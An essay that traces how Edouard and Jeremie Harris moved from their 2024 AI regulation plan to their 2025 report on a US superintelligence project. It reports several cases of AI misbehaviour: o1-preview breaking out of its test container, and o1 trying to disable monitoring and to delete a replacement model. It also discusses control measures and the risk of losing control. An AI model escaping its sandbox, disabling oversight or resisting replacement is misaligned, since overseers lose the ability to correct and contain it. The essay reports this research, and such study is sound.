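# How Edouard and Jeremie Harris moved from the 2024 AI action plan to the 2025 superintelligence report

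## The 2024 action plan and its limits on AI development

The brothers Edouard and Jeremie Harris co-founded Gladstone AI, a small firm that advises the US government on the national-security risks of advanced AI. They have written two long policy documents, a March 2024 action plan for the State Department and an April 2025 report on a possible US project to build superintelligence. Before Gladstone, they ran an AI company that went through the start-up incubator Y Combinator while Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, led it. They started briefing officials about AI in 2021. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, officials at many of the early briefings agreed that the risks were significant but said another team was responsible for them. The brothers eventually found the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation,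 which deals with chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

Work on the plan began in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, VentureBeat reported. The contract was worth $250,000. The third author was Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who had founded the firm with the brothers. The three drew on conversations with more than 200 people in the US, British and Canadian governments, at cloud companies and safety organisations, and at the frontier labs (companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems). GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, an interview with Jeremie Harris, dates the public release to 11 March 2024. The State Department commissioned the plan, but that did not make it government policy. Its first page carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own, and the department did not answer TIME's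 requests for comment.

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) warns of two kinds of catastrophe. Weaponization is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in ways they can no longer correct or contain. The paper ties loss of control mainly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that outperforms humans across all economic and strategically relevant domains. The labs had publicly said they expected to build AGI by the end of the decade or sooner.

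Many lab leaders had acknowledged the danger in public, but the action plan argues against leaving the problem to the labs because of their incentives. Whoever reaches AGI first could take most of the profit, so every lab has an immediate reason to build bigger systems quickly and no comparable reason to spend on safety or security that earns nothing. Weak security also makes weaponization more likely, because a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can run it. Jeremie Harris told TIME that he had grown up with the "move fast and break things" philosophy and still loved it, but he thought it stopped applying when the potential damage was this large.

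### From interim safeguards to a treaty

Under the plan, the executive branch first introduces interim safeguards meant to reduce risk over the next one to three years, including export controls on advanced chips and the rest of the AI supply chain. The government uses that time to set up basic oversight and train its own people. Congress then creates a permanent licensing regime, and American diplomats try to extend it abroad. Harris and colleagues divide the work into five "lines of effort" that overlap on purpose, following the principle of "defense in depth," which holds that several imperfect controls together can survive the failure of any one of them.

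The plan's first line of effort consists of interim measures: an AI Observatory to track the field, temporary safety and security rules for frontier developers, a task force to coordinate the agencies, and the supply-chain controls. The legal basis for the temporary rules was uncertain. The plan cited four statutes that might give the president enough authority, including the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for directing private industry, but acknowledged that they might not apply. In that case, it proposed asking the labs to comply voluntarily.

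Two further lines of effort cover government preparedness and AI safety research. Officials would get training in how AI works, agree on warning signs of a dangerous development, and write contingency plans for particular scenarios. Gladstone was itself in the business of briefing officials on AI, so it had a commercial interest in this recommendation. The federal government would also fund safety research, including work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), and develop standards for frontier developers.

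The fourth line of effort contains most of the proposals that made the plan controversial. Congress would create a regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA), with power to write rules and to license both the training and the release of advanced models. Developers would owe a legal duty of care, which would cover securing their model weights and preventing accidental harm, and they could be sued for breaching it. Serious defiance of the regulator, such as continuing work after an order to stop, could be a crime. In an emergency, FAISA could suspend a licence, order a lab to halt certain work, or, in the extreme case, impose a general moratorium. Companies could later sue for their losses if the emergency did not justify the order.

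The action plan also called on the government to urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights. Edouard Harris called this an extremely challenging recommendation to make and said the team had spent a lot of time looking for ways around it. They made it because a user with the weights can cheaply remove a model's safety guardrails. Nobody can recall a published model, and if it later proves dangerous, Harris told TIME, "all you can do is just take the damage."

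The last line of effort would extend the domestic rules into international law. An International AI Agency would monitor whether countries complied, and a separate regime among allies would control the supply chain. To help with monitoring, the government would explore granting export licences only for chips with technology that reveals their use in large training runs. The action plan stopped short of more intrusive monitoring, which might have pushed other countries to build a chip industry beyond American reach.

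### Breakout timelines and the compute tiers

To decide how strict the licensing should be, Harris and colleagues use the "AI breakout timeline", which is the time an actor would need to train a model equal to the current best from scratch. The phrase is similar to a term in nuclear policy, where breakout time is how long a state would need to produce the material for a bomb. Contingency planners work out how much warning the government needs of an emergency, and the regulator sets its thresholds so that the breakout timeline is at least that long. In their example, a regime aims for a timeline of 18 months to train an equivalent of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, under worst-case assumptions.

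A simplified calculation, using inputs that don't come from the plan, shows what such a figure depends on. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4, but a widely used outside estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵. Eighteen months is about 47 million seconds, so an actor would have to sustain roughly 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and if a training run achieves 40% of that, around 1,100 chips are enough. Doubling the number of chips would cut the time to nine months, and so would finding a way to train an equally good model with half the operations.

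The plan sorts models into four tiers by training compute, because a regulator can set rules for training runs above a given size even though it cannot count every chip. In *On the Gladstone Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) reviewed the full plan and argued for much higher compute thresholds.

| Tier | Example range in the plan | What it would mean | Where Mowshowitz would start it |
|---|---|---|---|
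| 1 | Below 10²³ FLOP | Developers may publish the weights | No lower limit |
| 2 | From 10²³ | Developers must test the model's abilities; a high score moves it to Tier 3 | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | From 10²⁴ | Government approval, strong security, no publication of weights | 10²⁵ at the lowest, more likely 10²⁶ |
| 4 | From 10²⁵ | Nobody may train it | 10²⁷ at the lowest, more likely 10²⁸ |

Models in Tier 2 would be tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and a score of 70% would move a model into Tier 3 whatever its compute. Developers could also choose to enter Tier 3, accepting its obligations in return for protection from strict liability (liability for harm regardless of fault). The plan called for strict security in Tier 3 on the grounds that a leak of the weights could not be undone and might endanger national security. Tier 4 would cover systems that no one should build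 yet because the risk of losing control of them was too great.

GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the table's threshold for Tier 4, so the example regime would have forbidden a model that OpenAI had released a year earlier. Google's Gemini Ultra would also have fallen into Tier 4, and Inflection-2, from a smaller start-up, would have barely qualified. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, would have needed approval in Tier 3.

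TIME described the example differently, placing the limit just above the compute used to train GPT-4 and Gemini. That version would allow the leading models of early 2024 but nothing much larger, while a limit of 10²⁵ would outlaw them. GPT-4's training compute is estimated at 2.1 × 10²⁵, about twice that limit, though the estimate is uncertain.

### Objections and replies

Mowshowitz accepted most of the action plan's account of the danger, but he considered its limits too strict. He thought that requiring approval above one threshold and prohibiting models above a higher one was the only sane structure available. In his view, a leak of GPT-3.5's weights would not have been a big deal, and within a year hardly anyone would have cared. He argued that banning GPT-4-class models would mean either withdrawing products already in use or granting their makers a permanent monopoly, and he saw no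 political path to a ban. He preferred to start strict controls at 10²⁶ operations, the level at which President Biden's 2023 executive order already required developers to report their training runs.

Edouard Harris replied in the comments under the post that all the numerical thresholds were "solely examples and not actual recommendations." He said they showed how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds from the plan's principles, and that the field was moving too fast for any fixed number to stay valid for long. He added that the report carried this warning in several places. Mowshowitz conceded the point about the numbers, but said readers will treat an example as a proposal, so authors should pick examples they would be willing to enact.

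I think both are right, but about different parts of the plan. The correction refutes the claim that the Harrises wanted GPT-4 banned.

The 2024 action plan recommended that Congress outlaw training AI models above a certain level of compute and let a new agency set that level. The agency could raise the limit as evidence of safety accumulated, or lower it if existing models turned out to have dangerous abilities.

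Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, doubted that the government would adopt such a ceiling. Federal policy at the time used compute thresholds to trigger reporting and oversight, and Allen told TIME that this was unlikely to change "absent some kind of exogenous shock." He also asked whether a ban on publishing weights would simply move open-source developers to Europe.

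The plan's most alarming material came from a few anonymous insiders at AI labs, and included an account of a major lab testing newly enhanced autonomous agents with no monitoring or controls. Mowshowitz pointed out that a sceptic could assume these were the three most worried people out of 200, and he wanted to know what share of those interviewed thought their own lab unprepared. Without that figure, the interviews are evidence that some insiders were frightened, but not of how common the fear was. The same is true of the estimates Gladstone collected of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe during 2024, which ranged from 4% to 20%. No such catastrophe occurred, which is slight evidence against the 20% estimate and almost none against the 4% one. David Bader, a computer scientist quoted in TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), saw "a lot of hype"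 in the field alongside real threats.

Mowshowitz also thought the action plan left out the best argument against it, which is that governments regulate badly. Lobbyists and agencies change a careful proposal before it becomes law, later officials expand it, and the largest companies learn to use it to their advantage. He still judged the plan better than doing nothing. But a proposal that gives one new agency licensing and emergency powers over a whole industry should have addressed this objection directly.

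The 2024 action plan responded to the objection that regulation would make America lose its lead. It argued that the rules would affect only a handful of frontier developers and leave most American AI work alone. Slowing those developers was partly intended, since some of their speed came from imposing risks on everyone else. The plan also argued that its security requirements would help the United States compete, because a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the weights. The security argument is the strongest, and it holds even for someone who cares only about beating China. The claim about narrow scope depends entirely on the thresholds. Mowshowitz expected very little harm to American competitiveness at his own thresholds, but grave harm at the plan's example thresholds, with development moving mostly to Britain and other friendly countries.

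The plan's larger gap was China. It called for an eventual treaty, with allied control of the chip supply in the meantime, but Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Beijing would sign or what would happen if it refused. A low compute limit makes the problem worse, because a country that stops its own labs at 10²⁵ FLOP cannot count on staying ahead of a rival that doesn't stop.

### Better algorithms and fixed thresholds

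The action plan acknowledged that a limit on compute would be hard to maintain even if everyone signed the treaty, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. GPT-4 originally needed 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the example ceiling of 10²⁵. Once efficiency has doubled, a developer can match GPT-4 with 1.05 × 10²⁵, almost exactly at the ceiling. After another doubling it takes half that, and a model once considered too dangerous to build needs only a licence. To hold ability constant, the regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, bringing more developers under the rules each time. A ceiling also gives labs an extra reason to look for the efficiencies that undermine it.

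The action plan said this trend could eventually make it "impractical" to contain advanced AI by controlling compute. It suggested that the new agency might explore blocking the publication of research that improves efficiency, but conceded, as TIME reported, that this could hurt the US industry and prove unfeasible. Much of the relevant research happens outside the big labs. One of the plan's examples was FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out a central step in running language models, and it is hard to see how a licensing agency for frontier labs would have prevented the publication of such work.

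By the end of 2026 the difficulty had arisen in practice. In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published internal data on the training of the company's Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan credited rapid algorithmic progress and argued that training compute was no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do.

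These figures are awkward for both sides of the 2024 argument. Most of the year's Claude models would have escaped strict controls on compute alone if the line were 10²⁶, which Mowshowitz thought more likely. The plan's example ceiling would have banned any that used more than 10²⁵. Anthropic has moved towards the lower number. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ by itself could miss capable models, and that since June 2026 the company had recommended starting regulation of large developers at 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The plan's Tier 4 also began at 10²⁵, but Anthropic wants that threshold to trigger oversight, not a ban.

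People still disagree about how much this weakens compute limits in general. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because a hidden project would need fewer chips than the agreements' designers had assumed. Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that the disclosure was about "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more compute. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that the newest training methods cut the requirement by a factor of three. Matching it would then still take about 10²⁶ FLOP, a large and fairly visible training run. These are an outsider's estimates, but they suggest that a compute limit can still constrain the most capable models if someone keeps revising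 it.

Kaplan would rather measure the models themselves. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic's proposal would test what a finished model can do and whether it can evade monitoring, and would measure how much of the work of building new AI systems it already does, with independent evaluators inside the labs. The 2024 plan had a crude version of the capability test in its 70% exam score, which could move a model into Tier 3 however little compute it had used.

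## The 2025 report on a US superintelligence project

The 2024 plan was mostly about how the government could license and limit AI development. A year later, in *America's Superintelligence Project*, the brothers asked what a government-backed project to build superintelligence would need to succeed, and how it could fail (Harris and Harris, 2025). They use "superintelligence" to mean AI systems significantly more capable than humans at all tasks.

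Other people had already proposed such a project. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had fired, published *Situational Awareness*, an influential essay arguing that superintelligence might arrive before the end of the decade and that the government would then step in. Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The Harrises took no position on whether to start one. They thought a crisis might force the decision abruptly, and that someone should work out the practical problems beforehand. Edouard Harris said in *Securing Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that it was not clear a project was the right decision. Perrigo, in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, described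 the report as hawkish in tone but neutral on whether to go ahead.

The brothers spent 12 months on the investigation and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, former state hackers, constitutional lawyers and people who build data centres. In November 2024 they toured a data centre full of AI chips with former members of elite US special forces units, who looked for ways to attack it.

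The report names hardly any of these people, so outsiders can't check who they are or how typical their views are. The public version also has large redactions. Some hide details of attacks, which is reasonable, but others hide strategy. A key objective of the project would be to develop AI-powered "denial capabilities", but the description of those capabilities is redacted, as is most of the passage on how to slow China down. The Harrises told Perrigo that an unredacted copy had circulated in the White House, which did not respond to a request for comment.

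### Why the Harrises see no American lead

The argument starts from the claim that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. The public evidence includes a Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms and a hacking group that sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff. A former defense official with long counterintelligence experience told the brothers that all the labs were severely compromised. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have let someone steal the company's most valuable model weights. The researcher said that staff had reported both flaws but the company left them unfixed for months.

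OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims appeared outdated and that it had a rigorous security programme. Greg Allen, who had doubted in 2024 that Washington would adopt a compute ceiling, agreed with the Harrises on this point. Allen said that criminal gangs had already hacked Nvidia and reached its intellectual property, and that China's intelligence services are far more capable. This is good evidence that China tries to steal from the labs and that stealing from them is fairly easy. The claim that China has succeeded at all of them is a plausible inference.

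According to the brothers, the law makes the problem worse because American agencies may not spy on American companies, while Chinese agencies can and do. The Chinese government may therefore know more about OpenAI's latest work than the US government does, and an advance at a private US lab might reach the Chinese military first. Some of the security specialists the brothers interviewed, including former National Security Agency (NSA) officers, thought that, on the present course, China would most likely wait until an American lab came close to superintelligence, steal its model, quietly sabotage its work and finish developing superintelligence in China.

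A thief could steal a lab's algorithmic ideas instead of its model weights. Researchers at the labs told the brothers that a single idea can make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert can explain it to another in ten minutes. In the report's hypothetical example, a model that costs $10 billion to train with published methods would cost a thief with such an idea $1 billion.

Harris and Harris conclude from this that the United States has no real lead to lose until it secures its labs. That is a little too strong on their own evidence, because a lead in hardware is harder to steal than a lead in ideas. They acknowledge in a footnote that a country whose model is stolen could still get better results from it than the thief if it has more chips to run it on. They also quote the head of the Chinese company DeepSeek, who named American chip controls as the main limit on China's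 progress.

### Cheap attacks and Chinese parts

The special forces operators were more worried about sabotage than the data centre's owners had been. One of them estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key part of such a facility. The brothers' more cautious estimate was that disabling a $2 billion site would cost $20,000 to $30,000. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months, possibly a year. The cheapest versions of the attack would be simple to block, and the brothers estimated that a fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

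Later events support the general worry about attacks on data centres. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. The strikes cut power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. But these were attacks by a state's armed forces, so they provide little evidence about whether a saboteur could do similar harm for $20,000.

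Many of the parts that keep a data centre running come from China, and some have no other supplier. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from IAPS, a separate policy institute, also finds a dependence on some Chinese-made components. The Harrises worry that China could hide backdoors in this equipment or stop delivering it. They expect waiting times for generators and transformers to lengthen "mysteriously" as Beijing diverts parts to its own data centres. This prediction is hard to test because the equipment was already scarce, and an ordinary shortage would cause the same delays.

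The chips depend on Taiwan. The brothers estimated that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could make the silicon for about 11.5 million H100-class chips a year at its Arizona factory, if the factory made nothing else. But a chip is unusable until a second plant "packages" it, joining it to its memory and power supply, and almost all of TSMC's packaging capacity was in Taiwan. A packaging plant planned for Arizona would open in 2028 with roughly a tenth of the company's target capacity. If China invaded Taiwan before then, America could have plenty of silicon but very few finished chips.

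The brothers think superintelligence would need the highest security level that AI security researchers use for model weights, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. This level requires completely isolated networks, constant inspection of devices, and defences against attackers who read a computer's activity from its electromagnetic emissions. One expert told them that even the level below would take 18 months to two years to reach. The highest level would almost certainly need new buildings, because some of the defences affect the basic layout. Several teams were studying whether owners could upgrade existing sites, and their preliminary answer was no. Edouard Harris told Perrigo that the country could end up with dozens of "stranded assets". Because a data centre can take well over a year to build, the brothers wanted the government to be ready to break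 ground within months.

There has been some progress since. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), developers can already use proven technology to build sites that protect models against advanced state attackers. These sites are purpose-built, which fits the Harrises' view, but they run finished models and don't train new ones. The brothers had also complained that the industry had no consistent security framework. In August 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets federal technical standards, published a first draft of one, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

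Securing the project's buildings is probably easier than securing its staff. A senior researcher at one lab told the brothers that well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad and that a fairly high share were Chinese nationals. Former intelligence officers said Beijing puts pressure on such people, and on some US citizens of Chinese origin, through relatives in China, starting with small penalties such as limits on a family member's healthcare. The Harrises propose intensive vetting, continuous monitoring of staff and a faster clearance process, and they want to make it easier to hire cleared foreigners. They admit that these measures raise constitutional problems, would slow research and would lose the project some of its best people. They also say that Chinese researchers have been invaluable to American AI, which suggests that the loss would be significant.

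### Delay, secure, build

Harris and Harris argue that a large lead over China should be the project's top priority, whichever danger someone fears most. If they fear weaponization, the country that comes second may face a rival with an unbeatable weapon. If they fear loss of control, a longer lead gives researchers more time to learn how to control the system. If they fear the concentration of power, Xi Jinping alone would control a Chinese superintelligence, whereas an American one could at least have checks on its use.

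They propose three steps to get this lead. The United States would actively delay China's progress, secure its existing AI research against theft, and only then push on towards a controlled superintelligence. The order of the last two follows from the claim about espionage, since faster research at a leaky lab helps China at least as much as America. The delay is there because nobody knows how long the control problem will take. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and needs 18 months of work on control before it can safely take the final step. Without some way to slow China by another year, it would have to choose between losing the race and building something it can't control. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

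The public part of the delaying effort includes stricter export controls. Chinese firms have got around blacklists by setting up new subsidiaries, so the brothers would replace the blacklists with lists of permitted buyers. They also want covert action against Chinese AI projects, which is the most heavily redacted part of the report.

The brothers insist that such operations belong in the project from its first day, and that defence alone would fail. A superintelligence data centre would use too much power to hide, so China would know about it and try to disrupt it. No site can withstand everything a major state could do. Good security would force an attacker to use methods that the United States could trace, and the threat of retaliation would deter the attacker from using them. The operators they interviewed said that nobody knows whether an offensive capability works until someone has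 used it against a real adversary.

Sabotage can also lead to theft. If an attacker disables the one secure data centre, the project must either stop and fall behind or move its work to a less secure building, where the weights are easier to steal. So protecting the weights also means protecting the data centre. But the brothers concede, in a footnote that credits the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, that this argument works only in a race. If each country were only trying to stop the other from building superintelligence, the victim of an attack could lock its weights away and wait.

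Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had described such a world, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, where any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect sabotage from its rivals. The Harrises cite the idea as a possible but potentially unstable equilibrium between the major AI powers. They accept that sabotage could escalate, in the worst case to nuclear war, but reply that a private American lab approaching superintelligence would provoke China anyway. That may well be true, but it is a better argument for being ready to retaliate than for attacking first.

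The obvious alternative to delaying China is an agreement with it. The brothers reject this under present conditions and report that none of the national security professionals they spoke to took the idea seriously. They give two examples of why trust is lacking: Russia systematically violated the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and China is expanding its nuclear arsenal while refusing to discuss it. Only the Russian example involves a broken agreement. China's secrecy is a reason to demand verification, but it doesn't show that Beijing would break an agreement it had signed.

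The Harrises say verification would change their minds. They want on-chip verification, meaning tamper-proof hardware that would let each country check the other's compliance without relying on trust. The technology is still years away, and they suggest that the project use its own AI systems to develop it faster.

### Control, and the choice not to build

A lead in building superintelligence is worth little if nobody can control the system. Harris and Harris describe a test in which OpenAI's o1-preview model had to retrieve text from a program that would not start because of a bug. The model scanned the network, found another mistake by the testers, and used it to break out of its software container, which nobody had told it to do, and get the text. The brothers say researchers privately told them of more such cases.

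They asked 12 current or former frontier lab researchers how likely humans were to lose control of a superintelligence once it existed. Typical answers ranged from 10% to 80%. Researchers with a financial stake in a lab answered much like those without one, which the brothers take as evidence that the concern is not a ploy to win favourable regulation. But a sample of 12 could reveal only a very large difference between the groups. The wide range of answers mainly shows that researchers close to the problem disagree about how hard it is.

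The Harrises are nevertheless optimistic, and expect researchers to solve the problem "well enough" for a national project's needs. They say that talented people are working on it and that America can't let fear of failure hold it back in a race. Neither point is a basis for estimating the chance of success. Their own account of the labs' plans is much gloomier. The labs intend to automate AI research and have each generation of AI systems help build the next. To keep those systems under control, the labs hope to detect deception inside a model, train it away, and find that the same methods still work on more capable successors. The brothers think that detecting deception and training it away both depend on major breakthroughs.

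Their proposals make more sense as preparation in case the optimism is wrong. Leaders responsible for strategy, security and control would all have to approve any training run likely to produce a dangerous capability. A full-time specialist in AI control would report directly to the head of the project and have some authority over what the project builds and deploys. Control research would get its own budget of computing power, and researchers who disagreed with their managers about the danger would have legal protection. The project would also test how well its models can deceive people, and would bar anyone from using a model alone once it was persuasive enough.

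The project would also begin with the narrowest tools that could give the United States a lasting advantage, and would wait to build broad superintelligence until its leaders were confident they could control it. This is probably the report's most useful idea about control, because a system that does one job is easier to test than one that can do everything. The redactions hide what the tools would be, so readers cannot judge whether they would be narrow enough to be safe.

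The brothers want the power to halt development established well before anyone needs it. The project might stop because of a serious security breach, technical evidence that control would be too difficult, or oversight that was close to failing. They don't say how much evidence would be enough in any of these cases, or who would make the final decision. A halt would also use up the project's lead over China, so stopping would be very hard if that lead were only a few weeks.

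The most cautious option is not to build superintelligence at all. Harris and Harris call this a valuable choice that does not currently exist, and say that better intelligence on Chinese AI might create it. Their explanation is redacted, but some of the logic is clear enough without it. A government that can see what its rival is doing has less reason to press ahead out of fear.

### Who would run the project and pay for it

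If the project solved both security and control, a handful of people would command the most powerful technology ever built. The Harrises point out that a political appointee on a four-year term could gain more power than any leader in history. Secrecy makes this harder to prevent because only a small group can know the important facts, and every check on its decisions takes time.

They use the nuclear chain of command as a model. The specialists told them that in some circumstances, commanders below the president have authority to launch nuclear weapons, with extra checks on how they use it. A superintelligence project could similarly let operators make some narrow, urgent decisions and send the rest to someone with more democratic accountability. The comparison is limited because the operator of a nuclear weapon chooses a target and whether to fire, while someone with a superintelligence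 can ask it for almost anything. The project would therefore also need a way to check the instructions.

Much of the chapter consists of questions the brothers leave open, such as how many people must approve a major decision and how to remove a leader whom a foreign power has compromised. They are firmer that the overseers should talk directly to the technical staff, because government officials and lab researchers both complained that the labs' policy teams filter what the government hears. They also think credible oversight would help America win allies in the race.

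The brothers suggest the Department of Energy as the lead department because it has expertise in supercomputers, infrastructure, security and nuclear nonproliferation. In December 2024, however, its officials told them that nobody could assemble more than one gigawatt of power at a single site within the next couple of years. People who were installing gas turbines said three to five gigawatts was possible. The brothers guessed that the officials had considered only low-carbon sources.

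Most of the specialists they consulted, including some inside the government, doubted that any department could run such a project day to day. The Energy Department would therefore supervise it at a high level and closely monitor security, control and the chain of command, while the frontier labs did the technical work in a public-private partnership. The White House has since given another official the lead on AI policy. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* that the president put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force in October 2026. None of the force's four appointed leaders came from the Energy Department, but its announced job was to coordinate the government's dealings with consumers and other outside groups, not to build a superintelligence.

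The government could not easily pay for the whole project. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost 20% of federal discretionary spending, and the brothers thought a secure national project would cost significantly more than that each year. They propose that private investors fund the growth in AI capabilities and take a share of the profits from any model the project can safely sell. Taxpayers would fund security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to support. But the investors would earn nothing until the project declared a model safe to sell, so they would have a strong incentive to press for that decision. The brothers acknowledge a risk of regulatory capture.

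Many of the recommendations do not depend on a national project. The NSA could help private labs with their security, the government could share intelligence about threats, and American factories could make more of the critical components. The brothers would also pursue the effort to delay China with or without a national project. They add that new power plants and data centres would still be useful if superintelligence turned out to be decades away, much as the fibre-optic cables of the dot-com boom were useful after the crash.

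## What changed and how the Harrises explain it

The action plan and the superintelligence report came out 13 months apart, and they give the US government very different jobs.

| Issue | 2024 action plan | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Role of government | Regulates frontier labs through a new licensing agency | Supervises and protects a public-private project, if the country starts one |
| Limits on US labs | Licences, compute thresholds, legal liability, emergency halts | No general licensing or compute ceiling; project leaders approve dangerous training runs and can stop work |
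| China | A country to bring into a treaty eventually, with chip controls in the meantime | The main adversary, which the US should actively delay |
| International agreements | A treaty, with an international agency to monitor it | No agreement until tamper-proof hardware can verify it |
| Lab security | A duty that the regulator enforces | The condition for having any lead at all |
| Loss of control | A reason to restrain development | A reason to build a long lead, and perhaps not to build superintelligence |

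### What stayed the same

The brothers were as worried about loss of control in 2025 as they had been in 2024, and they had more evidence. They cite tests of OpenAI's o1 model by Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems. When the testers led o1 to expect monitoring and a shutdown, it tried to disable the monitoring in 2% of cases. When it found memos about its replacement, it tried to delete the new model in 13% of cases. The situations were contrived and the behaviour was uncommon, but nobody had told o1 to do these things. Jeremie Harris's estimate of the danger doesn't seem to have changed. In February 2026 he said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?* that any probability from 10% to 90% was reasonable, and that this had been his answer for years.

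The Harrises trusted the labs no more than before. In 2024 they had blamed competition between the labs. The 2025 report includes a harsher view from a former OpenAI researcher, who guessed, while admitting to no direct knowledge of their thinking, that the company's leaders knew China had probably got in and didn't care. The researcher thought the leaders would face only minor punishment for bad security but would lose their power if they fell behind. Edouard Harris was a little less harsh in his 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, saying that lab security had been catastrophically bad at the time of the first report and that the labs had since made some progress, though nowhere near enough.

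Anonymous lab employees supplied much of the evidence for both reports. Looking back on the first investigation, Harris and Harris write that insiders told them foreign states were regularly stealing model weights, and that executives at some labs were shutting down researchers' calls for better security. One researcher described a running joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". During a tour of another lab, a researcher took Jeremie aside and urged him to recommend nationalising frontier AI research. The brothers considered that extreme and proposed a regulator instead. Some of their sources were already calling for a government takeover almost a year before Aschenbrenner's essay made the idea mainstream.

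The Harrises still supported export controls in 2025, but mainly to slow China. In 2024, Harris and colleagues had wanted controls on the supply chain so that the government could keep its options open while it worked out how to regulate. The brothers complained that the rules of January 2025 limited some countries to 50,000 advanced chips but did not count orders of fewer than 1,700. Thirty front companies each placing one order just under that threshold could roughly double a country's allowance. In Limitless' *U.S. vs China's Race to Superintelligence*, a podcast interview from June 2025, they argued that export controls alone would not be enough.

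### What dropped out

The 2025 report leaves out the 2024 plan's licensing agency and its general ceiling on training compute. Parts of both reappear in the project it proposes, whose leaders would have to approve dangerous training runs. They would base their decisions on a forecast of what a model will be able to do, whereas the 2024 regulator would have relied mostly on how much training compute the model used. These rules would bind only the project, so a private lab outside it could train models that the 2024 plan would have prohibited.

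The brothers dropped their proposed rules about which models a company may build, but they still wanted Congress or the president to impose stricter and more consistent security requirements on the companies that build and run AI data centres.

They also became less hopeful about a treaty. In 2024 Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that controls built into chips were a reason for optimism because they offered new ways to check whether countries were keeping their promises. A year later the brothers said the technology was years away. Edouard Harris added on The Cognitive Revolution that the specialists they consulted doubted whether any enclosure could reliably reveal tampering by a state with full control of the chip. He still wanted to spend a few billion dollars on the research in case it worked. This is one of the clearer changes of opinion, although Jeremie had not said in 2024 how soon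 the technology would be ready.

### Two ways of buying time

The two documents can be read as one strategy aimed at different people. Both propose ways to gain time for research on control, the 2024 plan by restraining developers in general and the 2025 report by securing American labs and slowing China. This is an interpretation, not the Harrises' own account of the shift, but it has a good deal of support. Harris and colleagues planned to use "the time gained" from interim safeguards to build up government oversight. Edouard Harris gave a similar reason for disrupting Chinese projects. He said the United States could also widen its lead by speeding up, but that would bring superintelligence closer and add risk.

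The problem with this reading is that delaying everyone gives researchers more time to prepare, while delaying only China may not. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States would reach superintelligence in 2030 and China in 2031. A treaty that delays everyone by two years moves the first arrival to 2032 and gives researchers two more years. If the United States instead delays China by two years, its lead grows from one year to three, but it still reaches superintelligence in 2030. Researchers gain no time from the longer lead unless American leaders stop just short of superintelligence and wait.

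The two plans share an aim, but the 2024 plan would have given a regulator the power to make the labs wait, while the 2025 proposals leave that decision to the project's leaders, who would also be under pressure to hurry. The later strategy therefore depends on those leaders choosing restraint when they are closest to winning. Harris and Harris warn that security rules that slow researchers too much could be as damaging as theft, and they want new software tools to make secure work less of a burden.

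### The "over-constrained" problem

On The Cognitive Revolution, Jeremie Harris called the situation "over-constrained", meaning that no solution can satisfy all its conditions. Slowing down could hand the lead to China, but racing could produce a superintelligence, which nobody knows how to control. Edouard Harris compared the task of controlling one to a toddler trying to contain an adult. He doubted that a country would gain much from having one under current conditions, because the system would pursue its own goals. The brothers also saw no possibility of a deal with Beijing until verification hardware exists.

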